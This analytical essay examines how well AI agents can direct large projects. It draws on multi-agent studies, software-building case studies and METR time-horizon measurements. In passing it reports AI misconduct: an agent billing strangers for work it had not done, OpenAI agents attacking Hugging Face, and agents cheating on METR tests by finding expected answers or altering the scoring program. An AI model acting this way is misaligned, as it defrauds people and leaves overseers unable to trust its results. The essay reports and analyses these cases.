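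Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a similar test that went worse. Seven models each got $300 and a computer for 72 hours, and they earned nothing. One billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done, and almost all of them chose to sleep for most of the time. An agent that sleeps for 40 hours has stopped looking for work rather than run out of attention or memory, much like the agents in Luo and colleagues' experiments that quit too early.

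### When a team does better than one agent

Seymour Cash is a single example of an agent directing another. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) is a controlled study of the question, with 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. The researchers compared a single agent with four kinds of team, and kept the tools, prompts and computing budget the same:

- **Independent:** the agents work separately, and the software combines their answers.
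- **Centralized:** an orchestrator assigns the work and collects the results.
- **Decentralized:** the agents discuss the work with each other.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs agents that can also talk to each other.

The first version of the paper, from December 2025, covered 180 combinations. Centralized teams scored 80.9% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents can study different parts of a question at the same time. On web research, decentralized teams scored 9.2% higher than a single agent, while centralized teams scored almost the same as one. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team scored 39–70% lower than a single agent. Teams also tended to improve results little, or worsen them, when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

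The equal computing budget partly explains the poor results on planning, because a team that uses tokens on messages has fewer left for the task. Equal budgets are a fair way to compare structures, but a company could give the team a larger one. The study doesn't show whether a larger budget would remove the disadvantage, so we can't tell from it whether the disadvantage is a cap on what agents can direct.

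Errors spread much further without a coordinator. The paper gives an amplification factor of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralized teams, relative to a single agent. These figures suggest that an orchestrator catches many errors that would otherwise reach the final answer, but still lets through more than a single agent would make. They can't be simple ratios of failure rates, because if a single agent failed on 10% of tasks, independent agents would have to fail on 172%.

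Adding agents also increases the need for coordination. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) takes its name from Fred Brooks's 1975 book, which argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. In the paper's experiments on building applications, token use per agent fell as the number of agents grew to about eight, then rose.

Eight isn't necessarily the best team size, however, because tokens per agent should fall when more agents share a job, even if they work inefficiently. Suppose one agent needs a million tokens to build an application, and eight agents need 200,000 each. Tokens per agent have fallen by 80%, but the total has risen to 1.6 million. The later rise in tokens per agent, in teams larger than eight, is more informative because it means the total grows faster than the team. If sixteen agents need 250,000 each, the total is 4 million,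 which is two and a half times what eight agents used.

### Three large software projects

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes how 16 agents wrote a C compiler in about two weeks. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. The agents used nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000 of computing, and produced 100,000 lines of code that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

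Carlini chose the goal and built the tests, but no agent directed the others. Each agent picked the next obvious problem and claimed it by writing a file to a shared folder. This worked while many separate tests were failing. Compiling the kernel was one large job, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established compiler, for most of the kernel's files and the new compiler for the rest, so each agent could look for bugs in different files.

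The finished compiler still needed GCC for one part of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and it produced slow code. New features often broke old ones. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but only partly succeeded.

**Cursor's browser.** Cursor makes software for programming with AI. Its paper *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) describes how hundreds of agents spent about a week building a web browser and wrote more than a million lines of code.

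Cursor first gave all the agents equal status and had them claim work through a shared file. Agents held their claims too long or failed to release them, and twenty agents got as much done as two or three. They also avoided difficult jobs, since no agent was responsible for them. Cursor then divided the agents into planners, which study the code and create tasks, and workers, which each complete a task without regard to the rest. Planners can create further planners for parts of the project. At the end of each cycle, another agent judges whether to continue.

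Cursor's engineers set the goal for the browser, and agents did most of the checking. The number of lines of code reflected how much the agents had done, but not whether the browser worked. Some outside developers reported that they couldn't compile the published code, though Cursor later fixed this.

Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs. Jarred Sumner created it, and Anthropic bought it in December 2025. Sumner used about 50 workflows of agents to port Bun, that is, to rewrite it on a different technical basis without changing what it does. The port came to 535,496 lines and took 11 days, with one engineer in charge.

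Sumner set the goal, and the original program largely defined what counted as correct. If the old and new versions give different results for the same input, something has probably gone wrong. This makes a port much easier to direct than a new product, where someone has to decide what the right result is. But where nobody tests the program's behavior, the two versions could differ for months before a user notices.

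These three projects show that one person can start and steer far more programming work than they could do alone. But people chose the goal in all three, and in the compiler project a person also had to reorganize the work when it got stuck.

### Can copies replace managers?

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, argues in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) that copying will remove the limit on a manager's attention. His example is Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, who can't follow the work of all his employees. Google could run as many copies of an AI Pichai as it had computers for. The copies could replace middle managers, review every change to the code and plan every product. They would share the same knowledge and aims, so less would get lost as instructions passed down. They could report what they learned to a larger central version.

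The cases support the first part of this claim. Nobody had to recruit or train Cursor's hundreds of agents, and they could all work at once. Copying agents clearly increases the number of decisions a company can make at the same time.

Copies of an agent may not understand each other perfectly. After a day on separate projects, two copies have different things in their context windows, and each can learn what the other knows only by reading about it. If 100 copies each write a 2,000-token report and all of them read every report, they read 20 million tokens, and 200 copies would read 80 million. An orchestrator can read the reports for everyone, but then the others depend on what it passes on.

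Agents that share the same judgment can also make the same mistakes. Seymour Cash missed the problem with the onion contract for the same reason Claudius did. The compiler agents, which ran on the same model and saw the same code, all worked on the same bug. A company of copies would need another way to get the variety that human reviewers bring, for instance by using several models or giving the copies different information.

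Patel is writing about future AI as capable as the best executives, so a 2025 model's failures at running an office shop don't refute him. A more capable copy would have known about the onion law, but it still wouldn't know what another copy learned that morning unless someone told it. Patel's central version would help if it could directly absorb what the copies learn, but current agents have to pass on nearly everything as text.

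### Does the orchestrator run out of room?

If each subagent sends back a 1,000-token report, a million-token window can hold fewer than a thousand reports, and context rot may make the orchestrator unreliable well before the window is full. This limits how many agents one orchestrator can direct at once.

Large groups of agents can exchange far more text than one context window can hold. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages during the incident in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. If the messages averaged 200 tokens, they would total about 14 million tokens, enough to fill a one-million-token window 14 times.

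None of the three software projects needed an orchestrator to read everything. The compiler agents coordinated through shared files and tests. Cursor added layers of planners, so no single planner had to follow every worker. The context window therefore limits how much one orchestrator can direct, but the system can grow by adding layers, as a company does. Adding layers leads to control loss, and none of these projects measured how much of the original goal was preserved at each layer.

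An orchestrator can become a bottleneck long before its context window is full. Cursor tried an agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts between workers, but removed it because it held up more work than it saved. The workers could already resolve most conflicts themselves. A larger window wouldn't have helped, because all the work would still have had to pass through one agent.

### Who checks the work?

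Human review is a tighter limit. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that the company had few enough vending machines for people to read almost every exchange with a customer. But people couldn't keep up with the agents' reasoning, tool use and messages to each other, so Andon Labs used other agents to monitor them.

The Bun port produced nearly 49,000 lines of code a day, far more than one person could check. If a careful reviewer can read 400 lines an hour, checking each day's code would take about 15 people working eight hours. Reading the whole port would take one person about 33 weeks. Sumner therefore can't have read most of it closely, and had to rely on tests, agents or samples. Samples catch common mistakes but miss rare ones. If the code contained 20 serious errors, a random 5% sample would find one on average.

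This isn't strictly a cap, because a company could hire 15 reviewers, but that would remove much of the saving from a project that was attractive because it needed only one engineer. Companies can avoid this cost when a program can check the work, for example by testing whether a compiler builds the Linux kernel. Even then, good tests are hard to write. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that many reported solutions on SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, reflected weak tests or leaked training data instead of real fixes.

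No test can determine whether a shop employee deserves another chance or whether a refund is worth the goodwill. People had to catch the onion contract and remind Luna about its attendance policy. Both problems were easy to see once someone looked, and the people looking were researchers studying the agents closely. A company that gave the same agents hundreds of shops would have much less attention for each.

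### Which cases get published

Anthropic owns Bun and sells the model that wrote the compiler, and Cursor sells software for directing agents. Both companies have much more reason to publish projects that worked than projects that failed. If ten teams each try to build a browser and one succeeds, readers may hear only about that one, and they can't tell from it whether the success rate is 10% or 90%.

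Carlini is more open than most about failures. He reports that earlier models could barely produce a working compiler and that Claude Opus 4.5 could pass large sets of tests but couldn't compile big projects, and he describes the remaining faults in detail. But he chose a compiler partly to push the model to its limit, and compilers have unusually clear specifications and good existing tests. Browsers and ports largely share these advantages.

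Failures also attract more attention than routine successes. An agent that writes to the FBI about a $2 fee makes a better story than one that restocks on time, and Andon Labs' business is finding agents' weaknesses. Its benchmarks are less prone to this bias than its anecdotes because it reports every model's average.

Estimating how often agents can direct large projects would require companies to announce the projects in advance and report all the results. Companies would also need to count the hours people spent on tests, instructions and repairs, because "one engineer" could mean a person who set a goal and came back 11 days later, or one who worked every evening to keep 50 workflows from going wrong.

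## How the length of tasks agents can complete has grown

By METR's time horizon measure, the best agents in early 2025 could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. A year later, they could complete about half of those that take 12 hours. If time horizons keep growing at this rate, task length will soon stop being an obstacle for many jobs. OpenAI's records of its own research work also show fast improvement, but agents failed many tasks that take only a few hours.

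### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the current version of METR's original paper, introduced the 50% time horizon. METR estimates it in three steps:

1. Skilled people attempt the tasks, and the average time of the successful attempts becomes each task's length. If nobody has succeeded at a task, METR estimates its length.
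2. Agents attempt the same tasks, and METR scores the results.
3. METR fits a logistic curve for each agent, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The curve gives the chance of success at each task length, and the 50% horizon is the length at which it crosses 50%.

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus describes one of the longer tasks. The agent has to write code that matches payments from different time zones and currencies, without processing any payment twice. The specification is 3,000 words long, and people took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes to complete the task.

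A time horizon measures difficulty by how long tasks take humans, so it doesn't show how long an agent can run or how much work it can supervise. According to METR's own list of differences between its original tasks and real ones, which Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*, none of the tasks involved interacting with other agents. Software scored every task automatically, few tasks required the agent to conserve a limited resource, and few penalized mistakes heavily.

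The people METR timed usually didn't know the project, and METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. An employee who knows the code might therefore need far less than two hours for a "two-hour" task.

Some difficulties may not be measurable in hours. *The "Length" of "Horizons"* gives the example of convincing Vladimir Putin to end the war in Ukraine. Much of a manager's work is a little like this, since persuading a supplier to take back a faulty order could take ten minutes or prove impossible. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the method to nine existing benchmarks, but these too consist of tasks with both a score and an estimated human time.

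### The series from 2025 to early 2026

The first five rows of the table come from TH1.1, the task suite that METR (2026) introduced in January. The last row comes from Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
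| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |

The intervals widen because METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes, and Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical artifact. METR gave only a lower bound of 16 hours for the next leading model, Claude Mythos Preview.

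A model's horizon can also depend heavily on a few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the older suite had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for leading models in 2025, so one or two extra successes raised a model's horizon significantly, and a developer could get them by training on similar problems. TH1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of them.

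### How fast horizons double

METR's estimate of the growth rate depends on the period and the task suite. The last column converts each doubling time into growth over a year.

| Period | Task suite | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 2019–2025 | Older suite | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | Older suite | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023 | TH1.1 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
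| Since 2024 | Older suite | 109 days | 10 times |
| Since 2024 | TH1.1 | 89 days | 17 times |

Growth has been faster since 2024 in both suites, but some of the difference in growth rate between the suites comes from remeasuring the same models. Two versions of GPT-4 have horizons 35% and 57% shorter under TH1.1, while GPT-5's is 55% longer, so the line between them is steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

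The times people take to complete the tasks are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for this uncertainty. An error as large as the typical difference between people's times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. If one person finishes a task in four hours and two others give up after eight, counting only the success makes the task look too short.

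The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon is too, so the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's stays the same. The growth rate would be wrong only if the error varied with task length. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more capable people, which would cause such an error. If it did, the harder tasks look shorter than they are, and horizons have grown faster than METR estimated.

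The growth has also surprised people who follow it closely. In *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, a METR employee writes that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a 50% horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. By March 2026, she thought the forecasts she had made early that year were much too conservative.

### The November 2026 update

METR designed its next suite, TH2, to address the shortage of difficult tasks. It published the results on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). TH2 reportedly gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth in a year. That growth is slower than TH1.1's estimate since 2024 (doubling every 89 days) but faster than its estimate since 2023 (every 131 days), so it is good evidence that rapid growth continued but not that it sped up.

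Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Two of these required judgment:

- Models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Press accounts differ on whether any were useful, but according to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of them useful.
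- Models scored philosophical arguments, and did worse than people.

These tasks are closer to a manager's work than the payment code is. Someone who designs a test has to decide what is worth measuring, and no program can check whether they chose well. Newsroom America explains that developers struggle to use reinforcement learning for such work because the training needs a clear and fairly quick signal of success. But two tasks are too few to establish a trend, and models that do badly on them now might improve quickly.

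### When agents cheat

An agent can sometimes pass a test without doing the task, for example by finding the expected answers or changing the program that scores its work. METR changed or removed some tasks in January 2026 partly because they were easy to cheat on.

In June 2026, cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol made its time horizon almost impossible to interpret. METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and at over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR didn't consider either figure robust.

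The difference is so large because the point where the curve crosses 50% depends on a small number of long tasks. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, completes three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. In the second case, the curve is still well above 50% at the longest tasks in the suite, and METR has to extend it far beyond any task the model attempted.

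The lower figure is more useful to someone who wants the work done. It may understate what the model can do, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it honestly. But an orchestrator that checks its subagents' work only by whether the tests pass will accept the five cheated tasks along with the three real successes.

### What agents complete four times out of five

The 80% horizons are much shorter than the 50% horizons. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's original figures for GPT-5 as two hours and 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The previous best at 80% was 20 minutes, shared by o3 and Claude Opus 4. METR's first estimates for Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14.5 hours at 50% and about one hour at 80%.

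The 80% horizon on METR's tasks has also grown quickly. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts it at four hours for Mythos Preview in early 2026, 12 times o3's figure from about a year before. That ratio is rough because METR's task suite changed, but agents were clearly getting better at completing tasks reliably, as well as at occasionally completing hard ones. The 99% horizon is far more uncertain because it depends on which curve is fitted.

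### OpenAI's records of its own research

METR's tasks come with complete instructions and automatic scoring, which ordinary work often lacks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often coding agents completed real research tasks on their own, grouping the tasks by how long a person would have needed.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
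| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI estimated both the success rates and the human times. Success varied greatly with the kind of work. OpenAI gives rates of 79% for monitoring a model's training, 35% for launching that training, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), also gives 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models train and take tests. Of these tasks, the agents did best at monitoring, which resembles the radar watch during which people's attention soon declines.

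With differences this large, the average could change just because researchers delegate different tasks. Suppose they give agents only two kinds of work, monitoring, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and writing code, where they succeed 25% of the time. If monitoring goes from a fifth of the tasks to two-fifths, average success rises from 36% to 47%, even though the agents are no better at either. The average can also fall while agents improve, if researchers give them harder work. OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks may have changed, so the doubling from 23% to 46% isn't a pure measure of improvement.

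OpenAI's researchers are also using agents far more. In September, OpenAI (2026) reported how much they used agents each day in mid-August, valued at the prices outside customers pay. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the later figures.

| | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Median researcher | over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
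| Researcher at the 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

At $2,400 a day, a year of 250 working days costs $600,000. OpenAI's real costs probably differ, since it runs its own models. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least 16. The Russian report also says agent running time rose from 0.5 to 5.7 "agent workdays" (eight hours of continuous running) per researcher per day.

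The researchers seem to value this help. In a survey of 101 of them, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's staff for three months, or 30% of its computing power, to keep their coding agents. But the question was hypothetical, and high spending alone doesn't show that the work was worth it. TechRadar reports that agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct.

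People still made most of the important choices. Researchers credited the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra mostly to people, though some on the pretraining team had developed ideas with Codex. The researchers also thought they were better than the models at choosing promising research directions, but one doubted that this would last long.

### Naam's argument

Ramez Naam argues that charts based on METR's tasks greatly overstate what agents can do in real work. He starts with a rule of thumb from those charts that the 80% horizon doubles with about every five-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Forecasters can use this rule to estimate the horizons of models that METR hasn't measured. Benjamin Todd, for example, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the best available models could complete tasks of 30–40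 hours.

Naam then compares such estimates with the companies' own data. He finds an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The benchmark-based estimates are about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts.

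The calculation below uses OpenAI's two groups of tasks for a rough check. It treats them as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale, and draws a curve like METR's through the two success rates.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Estimated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Estimated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend. The 80% horizon hardly grows, as Naam says, but this result is fragile because it comes from extending the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If the agents had succeeded on 11% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in March instead of 13%, the 80% horizon for March would be 22 minutes, and it would appear to be shrinking. Naam's estimate is better because he had data on more task lengths, but a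 small change in success rates can still change an 80% horizon a lot.

### How much of the gap is real

Part of the gap comes from whose working time each measure uses. METR bases its task lengths on how long people new to a project take, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates assume that one of its own researchers is doing the work, a task it rates at 16 minutes could take 160 minutes by METR's standard, which would reduce the 33-fold gap to about threefold. Ten times is the upper end of the range, so the remaining gap could be much larger.

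Real tasks can also fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as an ambiguous instruction from a researcher or a fault in the agent's tools. Such failures lower the 80% horizon a lot when success falls slowly with length. With a curve as flat as the one for October, making one task in ten impossible would cut the 80% horizon by almost two-thirds. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such problems, and says the uncertainty in this adjustment doesn't change his conclusions much.

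It may be a mistake to remove these failures. Excluding ambiguous requests makes a benchmark a better measure of a model's skill, but a manager has to deal with such requests. An agent that asks what an unclear instruction means will do better in a real job than one that guesses, even if both score the same on METR's tasks.

Measuring only unaided completion also misses much of agents' usefulness. An agent that does seven hours of an eight-hour job correctly and then needs a ten-minute correction fails by this measure, but it has still saved most of a day's work. This may be why OpenAI's researchers value agents that fail on more than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks.

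METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on November 5, supports this explanation. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on the company's version of the capabilities index, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though people were still in control and used the models largely as research assistants. Agents could therefore speed up research considerably without being able to do long projects alone.

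Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR's report as a sign that recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI improves itself with little human help, could be happening within a year. He wrote this before Naam's post, but the two disagree about where the evidence points. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but training compute is only one of those inputs.

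The report on Anthropic doesn't answer Naam's main objection, because the index it uses also consists of benchmarks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR warned that the index measures tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate real improvement. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check how well the gains carry over to other work.

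Naam is therefore right that nobody should read a benchmark horizon as the length of job an agent can do in a company. His evidence that real progress is slow is weaker, because it depends on 80% horizons, which are hard to estimate. OpenAI's success rates on longer tasks, by contrast, roughly doubled or better in seven months.

### What longer horizons change

Agents can complete increasingly long tasks, but the tasks they can complete with high reliability are still shorter. These two facts have different effects on how well an agent or a person can direct work.

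Longer horizons let an orchestrator assign larger parts of a project. Suppose a project would take a person 240 hours, and its parts can be done separately. If the agents' 50% horizon is one hour, an orchestrator that accepts a 50% success rate has to assign 240 parts. Each part takes two attempts on average, so the orchestrator checks about 480 results. If the horizon is 12 hours, it assigns 20 parts and checks about 40 results. The agents still succeed on only half their attempts, but the orchestrator has far fewer instructions to write and results to check.

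How much effort this saves depends on how the results are checked. If a program can test a 12-hour part as easily as a one-hour part, checking takes over 90% less work. If someone has to read everything the agents produce, each of the 40 results may be 12 times as long, which would leave the total reading unchanged.

Higher reliability saves effort mainly when it is high enough to let some work go unchecked. At the 46% success rate, a researcher who gives agents 16 two-to-four-hour tasks in a day can expect about seven to succeed. If each result takes 20 minutes to check, going through all 16 to find those seven takes five hours and 20 minutes. At 80%, about 13 would succeed, leaving much less to repair, but checking would take just as long unless the agents could reliably tell which three had failed.
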